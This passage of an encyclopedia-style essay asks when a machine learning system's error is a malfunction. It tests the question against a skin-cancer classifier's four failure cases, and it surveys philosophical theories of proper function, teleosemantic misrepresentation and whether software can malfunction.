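# Error as malfunction and error as normal operation in machine learning systems

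## Two ways for a machine to be wrong

A machine learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. All such systems sometimes make errors, in the broad sense of outputs, such as image labels, risk estimates or text, that are wrong by some stated standard. An error can come from a malfunction, in which the system or a part of it is not in the condition that things of its kind ought to be in, or lacks a capacity that they ought to have. It can also come from a system in good order. A thermometer with a cracked bulb gives a false reading and needs replacing, but a sound thermometer also gives a false reading if it has had too little time under the tongue.

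Philosophers use the idea of proper function to distinguish malfunction from error in normal operation for hearts, tools and beliefs. A thing's proper function is what it is supposed to do because of its history of selection or design. This account is hard to apply to trained models because nobody designed much of what they do.

For example, a clinic might use a program to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. A nurse photographs a lesion on a patient with melanoma, the cancer that causes most skin-cancer deaths, and the program classifies the lesion as benign. This could happen in at least four ways.

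- (a) Swapped channels: a software update has reversed the order in which the program reads an image's colours, so that the model receives red values in the place of blue ones.
- (b) Unfamiliar camera: the photograph comes from a type of camera that took none of the training images.
- (c) Threshold: the model is sound and the camera familiar, but the lesion's score falls just on the benign side of a sensibly chosen cut-off.
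- (d) Referral: the developers trained the model to predict which patients doctors referred for biopsy, and doctors would not have referred this one.

### How a model comes to behave as it does

Developers trained Moleanalyzer pro, a commercial skin-lesion classifier, on 129,487 images, 100,021 of them benign and 29,466 malignant (Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues, 2025, *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*). Dermoscopic images are taken with a magnifying instrument that shows structures below the skin's surface. The program shrinks each image to 299 by 299 pixels, each with three colour values, which gives a list of 268,203 numbers. The model is a very long formula that turns this list into a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as malignant.

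The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. Their initial values are useless for the task. Training improves them using a training objective, which measures how far the model's scores are from the correct labels. A common objective for a two-way classifier gives a penalty of −log(p) when a malignant image gets the score p, and −log(1 − p) when a benign one does. A melanoma with a score of 0.9 then adds about 0.1 to the total penalty, and one with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. For each batch of images, the training program calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the total, moves them all a little that way, and goes on to the next batch.

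Testing uses images that played no part in the adjustment. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) took five network designs already trained on everyday photographs and trained them further on a public collection of skin images. They divided the collection in five different ways, so that every image was a test image at least once. This produced 25 models, one for each design and division, after about two weeks on one graphics card.

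The last step is deployment, when the finished parameters are packaged with ordinary code that fetches the image, converts it to numbers and turns the score into a report. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe such packages on a platform that six Canadian hospitals have installed. On this platform, a model first runs in silent mode, where no clinician sees its predictions. The platform logs the model's version with every prediction.

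No one in this process writes down what a melanoma looks like. The developers choose the examples, the objective and the shape of the formula, and the model ends up following whatever rule lowered the penalty. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* says that a well-known skin-cancer network of 2017 generated its own criteria for detecting melanoma during training. Some such criteria would have surprised the developers. *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* cites a finding that algorithms are more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when the picture includes a ruler, presumably because doctors measure lesions that worry them.

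In *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) conclude from this that learned models in general have no functional specification of their own, because their functionality emerges from training on a sample of data. A functional specification states what a program must do, and programmers write conventional software to satisfy it. The paper therefore treats the sample, training process and model together as the thing to be assessed. This seems right as a description of where the behaviour comes from, but a clinic can still write down what it wants from a classifier. It matters a good deal whether such a document can serve as the missing specification.

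### The four cases outside the thought experiment

Swapped colour channels are a mundane bug. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking (2019)* traces it to conflicting conventions. OpenCV, a widely used image library, delivers colours in the order blue, green, red, while frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch use red, green, blue. The program does not crash, because the reordered numbers are still valid input. In *ML-EXray*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) deliberately introduced the bug into phone apps that ran standard classifiers on general photographs. Accuracy fell by 7 to 19%, depending on how heavily a model relied on colour rather than shape. Colour is one of the five features in the checklist that dermatologists use for suspicious moles, so a skin classifier might well suffer more, though that is a guess.

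The evidence about unfamiliar cameras is more direct. Vollmer and colleagues ran Moleanalyzer pro on a clinic's dermoscopic images and ordinary close-ups of the same 350 lesions. It missed 8 of 106 melanomas in the dermoscopic images and 38 in the close-ups. Because the lesions were the same, the difference must come from the kind of image. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, found a comparable drop with their own model. Its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each diagnosis equal weight, fell from 74.27% on the kind of images it had learned from to 54.92% on smartphone photographs. Switching from one dermoscopic camera to another is a smaller change than either of these and may reduce accuracy far less.

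The nearest real counterpart to the threshold case is the 8 melanomas that Moleanalyzer pro missed in dermoscopic images, the kind it was trained on. A lower cut-off would presumably have caught some of them, but at 0.5 the program was already raising false alarms on 48 of the 155 benign lesions. Vollmer and colleagues measured this trade-off on the close-ups. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.31 raised the share of cancers caught from 60.5% to 69.7% and reduced the share of benign lesions correctly cleared from 79.4% to 74.8%. The program found 18 more cancers and raised 7 more false alarms. The change seems worthwhile, and it shows that a cut-off can work well for one kind of image and poorly for another.

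Changing the cut-off would not prevent errors on some images. Cino and colleagues collected pictures that all their networks had got wrong and showed 190 of them, mixed with 80 that all the networks had got right, to six dermatologists with more than twenty years' experience each. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the doctors' agreement with the true diagnosis was 0.61 for the images the networks had got right and 0.08 for those they had got wrong. Blur or poor quality explained part of this, but the doctors flagged only 18 of the 270 images for it.

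The referral case has a simple structure. Suppose that a model has learned its target perfectly. If the target is referral, its score for an image x is P(referred | x). Developers may instead aim at cancer itself but have biopsy results only for referred patients. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, note that clinical datasets often give untested patients a negative label. On such labels the perfect score becomes

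P(referred | x) × P(malignant | x, referred).

Either way the score is low wherever doctors seldom refer, however many melanomas there may be among the lesions they pass over.

Leaving untested patients out of the training data does not solve the problem. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms, using only patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The target was whether a patient then received a stent or a bypass. Among tested patients, the models ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 74 to 77% of the time. Among untested patients, judged by serious cardiac events in the next 30 days, the figure was 38 to 48%, worse than chance. Those events are only a rough proxy for missed disease, but the result has a plausible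 explanation. Doctors catheterise a patient with an unremarkable electrocardiogram only if something else alarms them, such as the symptoms, so within the tested group an unremarkable trace can be associated with disease. The same misleading pattern appeared in a simulation with known probabilities, which removes every imperfection of training, so a model can meet its training objective perfectly and still mislead the people who use it.

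### Turing's two kinds of error

Turing (1950) answered the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes by arguing that it confuses two kinds of error. Errors of functioning come from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine "behave otherwise than it was designed to do". Errors of conclusion, such as typing a false equation, can arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output signals. The abstract machines that philosophers like to discuss are mathematical objects and by definition cannot make errors of functioning, so in that sense it is true that machines never make mistakes. But machines can make errors of conclusion, and one that reasons by scientific induction must be expected to do so occasionally. Turing extended the point to machines that learn: "Processes that are learnt do not produce a hundred per cent certainty of result".

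An error can be of both kinds, because Turing defines errors of functioning by their cause and errors of conclusion by their content. A loose wire that makes a machine type "0 = 1" produces an error that is both. All four wrong verdicts on the melanoma are errors of conclusion, and some may also be errors of functioning. The definition does not clearly settle whether the swapped channels caused an error of functioning. There is no mechanical or electrical fault, since every chip is doing what the software dictates, but the system as a whole does not behave as its designers intended.

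Buda and colleagues interpret errors of conclusion as failures in a program's design. This interpretation would fit the referral case, but it is narrower than Turing's account, in which an inductive method without design flaws will still sometimes produce a false conclusion.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study how far people can rely on computer systems use more precise terms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three that form a causal chain. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. Service is correct when it implements the system's function, which is "what the system is intended to do". An error is a part of the system's internal or external state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

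The swapped channels fit this chain. The fault is the incorrect line in the update, which lies dormant until the first colour image arrives. The error is the image then held in the computer's memory with red and blue exchanged, and it spreads as each layer of the network computes from the previous layer's results. The failure occurs when "benign" appears on the screen. If the score had stayed above the cut-off despite the swap, there would have been an error but no failure. The chain can continue beyond the program, because a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. The program's wrong verdict is a fault in the clinic, and the clinic fails when it sends the patient home.

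"Error" thus has a narrower meaning in dependability engineering than in discussions of classifiers. Engineers use it for a state of the system, which may never become visible. A classifier's wrong output, which is an error in the broader sense, is closest to what they call a failure.

The other three cases fit the taxonomy less well. Avižienis and colleagues accept that a service can comply with its specification and still fail because the specification did not adequately describe the system's function, and the referral model could be an example. In the camera case, one engineer might place the fault in a training set that lacked images from that camera, and another in the decision to connect it. In the threshold case, it is hard to say what the fault would be, or whether there is one. The taxonomy leaves room for such disputes by describing failures as sometimes "subjective and disputable".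 It also counts a system as dependable if its failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable.

None of the four cases comes with a warning, either. Kadoury and colleagues report that 92 of 607 jobs at the Montreal Heart Institute failed because the files contained no suitable images, and the platform rejected each one before the model ran. The engineers would call those failures signalled, whereas the verdict on the melanoma arrives promptly and in the right format.

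### Versions and copies

A last ambiguity is which thing has gone wrong. A type is a design or a model version, and a token is one copy or running instance of it. Version 4 of the classifier is a type, and the copy on the clinic's server is a token. In the referral case, every copy gives the same bad advice, and no copy departs from its version. The swapped channels are harder to classify. If the update reached only one clinic, that clinic's copy differs from all the others. If the maker sent it to everyone, each copy matches the new version exactly, and the error shows only in comparison with the older version or the code that prepared the training images. The parameters have not changed, so anyone who identifies the model with its parameters will say that nothing is wrong with the model. Some philosophers hold that no copy of a program can malfunction, because they attribute every failure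 to the design or the hardware.

The clinic has to decide whether to undo the update, stop using the camera, carry on as before, or ask for a model with a different target. If the patient comes to harm, a lawyer will want to know whether the device was defective. Which of the four verdicts is a malfunction, by what standard, and what does the answer mean for the people who have to act on it?

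## How a thing can fail without being broken

When we call a heart or a can opener broken, we compare it with what it is supposed to do. Philosophers disagree about what sets this standard. Some say it comes from the history that produced the thing, and others say it comes from what the thing now contributes to a larger system.

### Functions that come from history

In the 1970s, Larry Wright explained a thing's function in terms of why it exists. In his formula, an organ X has the function Z if "X is there because it does (results in) Z". The present tense is a problem, since nobody's heart came to exist because of what it is doing today. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects that Wright declines to read the "because" as a claim about what earlier hearts did, and so never explains how the "because" works.

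Millikan's own definition looks to the past. Roughly, a thing has the proper function F if it meets either of two conditions:

- It is a copy of earlier things, or a copy of a copy, and it exists because those things performed F with the help of the features it has copied.
- It is the product of a device that has F as its own proper function and normally performs F by making things of this sort.

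Hearts meet the first condition. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and pass on the genes that build hearts, so today's hearts exist because earlier ones pumped. The second condition covers new things. Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, give the example of a Polaroid camera, whose function is to produce a picture of whatever someone points it at. A picture of tonight's sunset gets its function from the camera, although no earlier picture was quite like it.

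Karen Neander offered a narrower definition for physiology in 1991, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes. On her definition, an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors spread their genes and that led natural selection to favour the genes responsible for the organ. Thumping is not a function of the heart, because the noise did not help those ancestors. Philosophers call definitions like this selected-effects accounts. Some versions count only recent selection, so they don't treat a penguin's flippers as defective for being unable to fly, even though the flippers descend from wings that selection once favoured for flight.

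This gives a standard that a thing can fall short of. An organ is a heart because it descends from earlier hearts, and its function depends on what those hearts did. Both are facts about the past, and a torn valve changes neither. The organ therefore keeps the function of pumping even after it has lost the power to pump, and to have the function without the power is to malfunction. Mere resemblance to working hearts could not do the same job. As Millikan points out, a piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one, while a can opener built on a new principle may resemble no other and still be a can opener, even if it never opens a can. (The functions of tools come from design, which raises questions of its own.)

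According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who base theories of the mind on this standard generally agree that it doesn't by itself imply anything about what anyone ought to do. A tapeworm that has lost its hooks is defective, for example, but that gives nobody a reason to help it.

The historical view has a strange consequence for things that arise by accident. Suppose scattered molecules came together by chance to form an exact duplicate of a living person. The thing in its chest would pump blood just as a heart does, but on Millikan's definition it would have no function, so it could not malfunction. Millikan accepts this and compares the duplicate's heart to fool's gold. Millikan is describing a phenomenon in this world, where nothing so complex has ever arisen without the right sort of history, not analysing what people would say about every imaginable case.

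### Functions as present contributions

Robert Cummins proposed a rival account in 1975. Scientists often explain what a complex system can do by breaking that ability down into simpler abilities of its parts. The circulatory system can transport oxygen, hormones and waste because the heart can pump, the valves can direct the flow and the capillaries can exchange materials with the tissues. Relative to such an analysis, something a part can do in the system is its causal-role function if the analysis correctly explains the system's ability partly by it. How the part came to be there is irrelevant, so the accidental duplicate's heart has a causal-role function.

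On Cummins's definition, clouds have a function, which is to make rain in the water cycle. Millikan grants that clouds function as rain producers but denies that they have a purpose. Malfunction is a more serious difficulty for the definition. A part has the function φ only if it can do φ, so a malfunctioning part would have to be both able and unable to do φ, which is a contradiction. It seems that a heart that can no longer pump has lost its function and so cannot be failing at it.

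Many defenders of the account accept this and deny that it matters. Christopher Boorse, for example, holds that opening cans may be the typical or intended function of a can opener that cannot open them, but is not its function without qualification. Paul Sheldon Davies argues that biology does not need the concept of malfunction. Others add a statistical norm, so that a part functions abnormally when it does less than such parts typically do. This norm has trouble with defects that become common. *Biological normativity* (Veit, 2021) repeats the objection that an animal infested with parasites is in poor condition even if its whole population has had them for a generation.

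A bolder defence denies that there is any contradiction, because "able" is incomplete until the circumstances are specified. A doctor who calls a failing heart curable means that it can pump well with medicine, exercise or surgery. The same doctor will say that it cannot pump well unaided, and both statements are true. So the failing heart does have the ability that matters to the circulation, but it needs treatment to use it.

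All the conditions for a heart to pump well divide into those already in place, B, and those that something must still supply, T. B ∪ T is the same for a healthy heart and a failing one, but in the failing heart one condition has moved from B to T, namely that the muscle is strong enough for the blood pressure it works against. A part is then dysfunctional if its T includes everything in the T of some reference part, plus at least one more condition.

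This removes the contradiction, and it fits the way doctors and mechanics think about repair. But it needs a reference heart, which the causal analysis does not supply. If the reference were an athlete's heart, most hearts would count as dysfunctional. A defender can take the reference from statistics, the history of selection or a designer's intentions, but then Cummins's account seems able to accommodate malfunction only by using a norm from outside the analysis.

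### Normal conditions

A desk lamp gives light when someone presses the switch, but not if it is unplugged or under water. When we say what a thing does, we tacitly mean what it does under normal conditions. The historical account therefore has to explain what normal conditions are, a question Millikan raises. Defining them as the conditions in which the thing works properly would be circular. They cannot be average conditions, because if someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, and the remaining mouse would count as disposed to explode under normal conditions. They cannot be the most favourable conditions either, because a mouse would do best in a world without cats.

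Millikan also defines normal conditions historically, as the circumstances in which earlier things of the kind performed their function and which help to explain how they did so. These conditions can be very rare. The function of a sperm is to fertilise an egg, and the normal conditions for doing so include an egg within reach, which few sperm ever have.

Most sperm never fertilize an egg, so they fail to perform their function even though there may be nothing wrong with them. Likewise, a well-functioning missile may miss because its target swerves. In a 2023 paper that Fagerberg and Garson quote, Millikan distinguishes failing to perform a function from malfunctioning because a sound trait often depends on help from its surroundings or the rest of the body, and does not always get it.

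The heart of a drowning person is a harder case. It stops because its muscle runs short of oxygen. Its normal conditions include a supply of oxygenated blood, so on Millikan's distinction it has at first failed without malfunctioning. It may beat again without repair if the oxygen returns soon enough, but after too long without it, muscle cells die and the heart is broken, because it cannot pump properly even in normal conditions. *A Domino Theory of Disease* uses the term "somatic mismatch" for a mismatch between a part and the body's internal environment, as distinct from a dysfunction, and the term seems to suit the earlier stage. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, makes a similar judgement about a perfectly functioning heart that fails to pump enough blood under extreme pressure.

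Fagerberg and Garson reject the whole distinction. They hold that anything that fails at its function is dysfunctional, and that the apparent exceptions come from naming the wrong function. The heart pumps, which circulates blood, which in turn feeds the cells, but only the proximal effect, pumping, is the heart's function. If a clot stops the circulation while the heart goes on pumping, the heart has not failed at its function. Many functions are also conditional. A toaster's function is to heat its coils when someone presses the lever and the power is on, so an unplugged toaster is not failing. On this view, presumably, a sperm's function is something like swimming, and a missile guidance system's function is to steer by the signals it receives.

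Fagerberg and Garson's best argument is about repair. Neander observed in 1995 that when blocked fallopian tubes prevent a female mammal from conceiving, biologists do not say that her ovaries are malfunctioning. If the ovaries had the function of bringing about pregnancy, and every failure of function were a dysfunction, then the whole reproductive system would be dysfunctional and a surgeon would not know where to start. Neander's solution was to let a part have both remote and proximal functions, but to say that it malfunctions only when it cannot perform its most proximal one. Fagerberg and Garson find this needlessly complicated. On both views, though, the surgeon should treat the tubes, and the remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call a remote effect a function.

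The stricter view still needs a principle for deciding which conditions are part of a function, as the heart without oxygen shows. The heart no longer performs its proximal function, pumping, and Fagerberg and Garson say that an environment can cause dysfunction by causing failures of this kind. But the heart needs oxygen much as the toaster needs electricity. If the toaster's function includes the condition that the power is on, it is unclear why the heart's function doesn't include the condition that oxygen is arriving. The missing principle will probably resemble Millikan's normal conditions.

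### Four ways of failing

A failure can come from a broken part, such as a torn heart valve. It can also come from a working part outside its normal conditions, such as a healthy heart deprived of oxygen. A working part can fail even in normal conditions, either by chance or because its design trades one kind of error against another. A sperm may come within reach of an egg and fail because another sperm fertilizes it first, and a missile may miss one time in ten even when everything is as its designers intended. A working part can also succeed at a job that no longer suits the organism or machine it belongs to.

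A newly hatched gosling forms a lasting image of the first large moving object it sees, usually its mother, and then follows whatever matches that image. Jerome Wakefield, who defines mental disorder as harmful dysfunction, imagines a gosling that sees a porcupine first. He thinks something inside this gosling is dysfunctional, because it would keep seeking porcupines even with its mother beside it.

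Fagerberg and Garson ask which part of the gosling that imprinted on a porcupine could be dysfunctional. The imprinting device recorded the first large moving object, as it should. The image then acquired a function from the device, as the sunset picture did from the camera, and that function is to make the gosling follow porcupines. If the image also had the remote function of making the gosling follow its mother, the gosling would have to follow its mother by following a porcupine, which is absurd. They also suspect that people see a dysfunction partly because the gosling's prospects are grim, and that no one would look for one if it had imprinted on a kind human who fed and sheltered it.

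They seem right that no part is broken, but Wakefield has noticed a real difference between the two cases. The heart may recover once oxygen returns, but restoring normal conditions does not help the gosling that imprinted in abnormal ones, because the goal it now pursues has to change.

In *Biological Criteria of Disease*, Matthewson and Griffiths (2017) also list four ways of going wrong, but theirs are different. They want to show that the line between the normal and the pathological has an objective, biological component. Veit sets out their examples, and the table matches them with the four ways described here.

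| Way of failing | Example | Remedy | Closest case in Matthewson and Griffiths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken part | Heart with a torn valve | Repair or replace the part | Mechanism failure: a mouse with faulty receptors for leptin, a hormone that controls hunger, becomes obese |
| Sound part outside its normal conditions | Heart without oxygen | Restore the conditions | Abnormal environment: male glow-worms cannot find mates where artificial light is strong |
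| Sound part that misses in normal conditions | Sperm that loses the race to an egg | Try again, or accept a different trade-off | Heuristic failure: a water flea grows costly spikes against predators that never come |
| Sound part serving an unsuitable end | Gosling that follows a porcupine | Change the end | No exact match |

The water flea's spikes depend on how many predators its mother met. This is a good bet on the available information, but it sometimes loses. People make similar bets before birth. Many children conceived during the Dutch famine of 1944–45 later developed obesity, diabetes or heart disease, and one hypothesis is that their metabolism had prepared them for a life of scarcity. If so, they failed in two of the ways. A reasonable bet lost, and then a sound metabolism served an end that did not suit a well-fed adult.

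One item on Matthewson and Griffiths's list has no row in the table. A monkey flower in poor soil flowers early and produces few seeds. Its surroundings are harsh but not abnormal for the species, and the plant responds to them as well as it can, so no part of it has failed. They include the case because they recognise two biological standards, whether a trait has the effects for which selection favoured it and how fit the organism is now, and the flower falls short only on the second.

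Peter Schwartz objects that something can go wrong *for* an organism without anything being wrong *with* it, and that only the failure of a mechanism counts as the latter. Veit defends the longer list, partly because biologists talk in all four ways. Fagerberg and Garson side with the stricter reading. If the glow-worm is dysfunctional because the lights make its search fail, then so is an airline passenger who is frightened by a horror film but cannot flee because of the seat belt. Whatever one decides about disease, Schwartz's distinction is the useful one for deciding what is broken. In the table, only the first row describes something wrong with the part itself.

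### The frog and the pellet

States that represent the world can also fail by being false. Teleosemantic theories hold that what a mental state represents depends on functions. Their defenders turned to functions partly because simpler theories could not explain error. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If a belief represented whatever causes it, Joan's belief would mean "a cat or a small fox is present", and it would be true. The same reasoning would make every other mistaken belief true. Functions allow for error because a thing can have a function without performing it.

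Much of the dispute about how a thing can fail without being broken concerns frogs. A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in the wild are mostly insects. It snaps just as readily at lead pellets, and can swallow enough of them to weigh it down. The question is whether a frog whose eyes, brain and tongue all work properly has made a mistake about the pellet.

On Millikan's reading, a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it. What a signal means depends on the part of the animal that uses it, the "consumer", and on the circumstances in which the consumer's response does the animal good. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* explains the idea through the alarm calls of monkeys. Monkeys that hear one call run into the trees, those that hear another look up, and those that hear a third look down. The calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because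 the responses help a monkey survive when those predators are near. Snapping helps a frog only when it brings in food, so the frog's signal means something like "food there", and a pellet makes it false. The frog misrepresents without malfunctioning, because it is a healthy animal in conditions where small, dark, moving things are not food.

Neander reached a different conclusion in "Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning" (1995). The proximal job of the frog's detector is to respond to small, dark, moving things, so this less specific content is what the signal represents. A pellet is small, dark and moving, so the signal is true and the unbroken frog is not mistaken. The frog would be mistaken if the signal occurred with no such thing in view, and in ordinary conditions that would suggest damage. Neander's 2017 theory supports the same conclusion. *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without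 Intentionality* (Mendelovici and Bourget, 2020) describes it as requiring visual content to come from what the retina can pick up, which includes shape and location but not nutritional value.

The choice between these readings affects what we can infer from an error. If Neander is right, a false signal in a simple system like the frog's usually means that something is broken, but if Millikan is right, we can't infer anything about the frog's condition from a false signal until we know about its surroundings. The two readings also suit different explanations. "Small, dark, moving thing" helps explain why the frog treats pellets and flies alike, while "food" helps explain why snapping has kept frogs alive. Both readings have awkward consequences. Millikan's implies that the frog represents a property its eyes cannot detect, and Neander's implies that a frog can fill its stomach with lead pellets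 and starve without ever having been wrong.

Selection does not obviously settle whether a detector is for small, dark, moving things or for edible things. As long as most small, dark, moving things are edible, a detector for one is as good as a detector for the other. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* counts this indeterminacy problem among the most prominent objections to naturalistic theories of content. It argues that no earlier account solves the problem, and offers a new version of teleosemantics intended to do so.

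John Haugeland used a similar example to argue that biology cannot separate misrepresentation from malfunction. In his example, a bird avoids yellow butterflies, most of which are poisonous where it evolved. When a healthy bird rejects a rare harmless yellow one, Haugeland sees no ground for saying that it mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one, because its response can only mean what normally triggers it. Toribio replies that the bird did make a mistake. These birds use yellow as a sign of poison when looking for food, and here the sign was wrong even though the bird was working properly.

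Toribio calls this "mindless misrepresentation" and distinguishes it from cognitive error, for which someone is answerable. Joe, a trained logician, knows that London is larger than Paris and has learnt that Paris is larger than St. Louis, yet asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. Unlike the bird, he can be asked for his reasons and should have done better. In Toribio's view, teleosemantics can explain the bird's kind of error but not Joe's.

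### Being wrong all the time

Angela Mendelovici accepts that teleosemantics allows for occasional error but argues that it excludes reliable misrepresentation, in which a creature repeatedly makes the same error. By her definition, a type of representation reliably misrepresents a property P if some of its instances attribute P to objects, most or all of those objects lack P, and it does or would wrongly attribute P in the same circumstances on other occasions.

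Artiga, in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that such cases are common and that the theory handles them easily. Cockroaches have fine hairs at the rear that respond to fast-moving air, and they run when the movement passes a threshold. Selection favoured this response because a predator sometimes caused the movement. The signal therefore means that a predator is near, even though it is probably false most of the time. Selection doesn't require a signal to be usually true, so frequent false alarms can be part of a sound design.

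Mendelovici might insist on cases where none of the objects has the property. Artiga offers one. A toad darts at elongated things that move along their own axis. If it grows up in a laboratory where all such things are nutritious pellets, it will misrepresent them as flies all its life. Mendelovici responds that this error would not last, because the pellets feed the toads, and so the signal would soon come to mean "pellet". Artiga answers that the content changes only when selection has had time to act, which can take many generations.

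In the remaining kind of case, a state would represent P even though a different property, Q, explains why selection favoured the state. Artiga agrees that teleosemantics rules this out but doesn't see that as an objection, because the theory is the claim that a state represents whatever explains its selection. Any theory that gives sufficient conditions for something rules out cases where the conditions hold and the thing is missing.

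This is logically correct, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks there are actual cases of the excluded kind. Mendelovici and Bourget think colour vision is one. People see red as more like violet than like yellow, but surfaces that look red and surfaces that look violet each reflect light more like yellow-looking surfaces than like each other. Mendelovici and Bourget conclude that colour experience represents simple qualities that objects arguably do not have, and that it is useful because it does so consistently. Their evidence is largely introspective. Neander instead relies on the science of visual processing to determine what perception represents, and accepts that colour perception represents ways of reflecting light. The disagreement is therefore about what counts as evidence of content, which Artiga's argument does not settle.

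### Can anything malfunction at all?

Davies has a more radical objection, aimed at the chief advantage that the historical account claims over its rival. He argues that selected-effects theories cannot allow for malfunction either:

1. A selected-effects theory gives a type of trait the function F because past members of the type did F, and because their success caused the type to persist.
2. Those successful members had a property that enabled them to do F, and selection favoured that property. Among peppered moths in soot-darkened woods, for example, selection favoured dark wings, not wings in general.
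3. The theory must mean the same type throughout. The type that persists and has the function is therefore the type with the favoured property.
4. So a trait belongs to the functional type today only if it has that property.
5. A trait that cannot do F, because of a defect, disease or damage, lacks the property and does not belong to the type.
6. A trait malfunctions only if it belongs to the type and cannot do F. Hence no trait malfunctions.

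Defenders cannot avoid the problem by interpreting "type" from the start to cover every variant, because the theory would then assign functions to variants that selection eliminated.

Ema Sullivan-Bissett first replies that Davies's argument shows, at most, that a trait must start with the favoured property to belong to the type. It does not show that the trait must keep the property to remain in the type, and Davies gives no separate argument for that. A heart that pumped for sixty years and then failed can therefore count as malfunctioning. This reply still leaves out hearts that were defective from the beginning, which any satisfactory account should include.

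For these, Sullivan-Bissett rejects step 3. Selection favours a capacity by favouring the heritable structures that produce it, and the same kind of structure can occur without the capacity. A trait belongs to a functional kind if it descends from traits that had such a structure and that selection favoured for doing F, and if its own structure falls within a certain range. One way to set the range is by how far the activity of the genes that built the trait departs from the gene activity that built its successful ancestors. "Type" does then change its meaning between the start of the theory and the end, but the change is explicit and is explained by the fact that the success of working hearts caused a wider class of hearts to exist, some of which do not work.

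In Holt-Oram syndrome, mutations in a single gene, TBX5, often leave a defect in the wall between the left and right sides of the heart. The organ pumps less effectively, but it developed much as a normal heart does, so it is a malfunctioning heart. If development goes so badly wrong that it produces only a lump of tissue, the lump is not a heart and therefore cannot be a defective one.

The weak point is the width of the range, which Sullivan-Bissett describes as whatever counts as a reasonable attempt at building a heart. She accepts that this is vague in the abstract but says the biology of each case will make it more definite. This vagueness is tolerable, since any account will have trouble saying exactly where a malformed heart ends and a lump of tissue begins. Maarten Franssen finds another fault in Davies's argument. We can explain why hearts persisted as long as past hearts pumped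 on average. The successful lineage therefore always included some defective hearts, and a defective heart today can belong to it too.

Sullivan-Bissett and Millikan still disagree about how often things malfunction. If radiation disturbs a heart's development, and the result is close enough to a normal heart but cannot pump without help, Sullivan-Bissett says that it malfunctions. Millikan instead describes it as a heart that developed in abnormal conditions. Millikan has come to think that malfunction in the strict sense is very rare, if it happens at all, and that things usually fail to perform their functions because their conditions are not normal.

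## Whether software can malfunction at all

Millikan thinks that living things seldom malfunction in the strict sense, and some philosophers of computing hold that a copy of a program never does. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) define malfunction for ordinary tools and argue that copies of a program cannot meet the definition. Some engineers hold a similar view. According to the engineering blog Entropic Thoughts, hardware can fail when a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, but software is pure design and does what its authors designed it to do.

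### Dysfunction and misfunction

A tool can go wrong by doing less than it should or by doing something it should not. Floridi and colleagues say that a token *dysfunctions* if it is less reliable or less effective in performing its function than one justifiably expects of tokens of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the engine, but it fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel, so it is less reliable than a normal starter motor. A cracked windscreen wiper that leaves streaks is less effective than a normal wiper.

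How well one may justifiably expect an artefact to work depends on its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if it hits as often as other guns of its type, leaving aside the broken ones. If a whole model of ballpoint pen writes poorly on most paper, no single pen of that model dysfunctions, because each writes as well as such a pen can be expected to. Floridi and colleagues are still reluctant to say that these pens function properly, and instead call the model badly designed.

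A token *misfunctions* if it can do its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect. Certain Olympus film cameras took good pictures, but a defect in the flash circuit made them overheat, which could burn the photographer. Floridi and colleagues define a camera's function as taking pictures and treat safety as a constraint on how it does so. If the function were to take pictures without burning anybody, overheating would be an ordinary dysfunction. They argue that a function defined in this way would also have to exclude smoke, foul smells, distracting noises and so on without end.

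Types can misfunction too. One model of gas cooker scorched kitchen floors because it lacked an adequate heat shield underneath. No part of it had failed, but other cookers do the same job without damaging the floor.

Cars are harder to classify. Their exhaust is harmful and gives people some reason not to drive, but people don't treat it as a fault that needs repair. Floridi and colleagues argue that a harmful side effect is a misfunction only if it is avoidable. An engine that burns petrol has to pollute, whereas an oven does not have to scorch the floor. A harm counts as avoidable only if there is an alternative that is about as useful and that people can get without extraordinary effort. The same car's exhaust will therefore become a misfunction once clean vehicles are cheap and easy to refuel.

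### The argument that copies of a program never malfunction

For Floridi and colleagues, a software type is a compiled program, and a token is one copy of the file that a computer runs. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. A token malfunctions only if it dysfunctions or misfunctions.
2. To do either, it must compare badly with normal tokens of its type.
3. All copies of a program carry the same instructions, and the program fixes what their function is.
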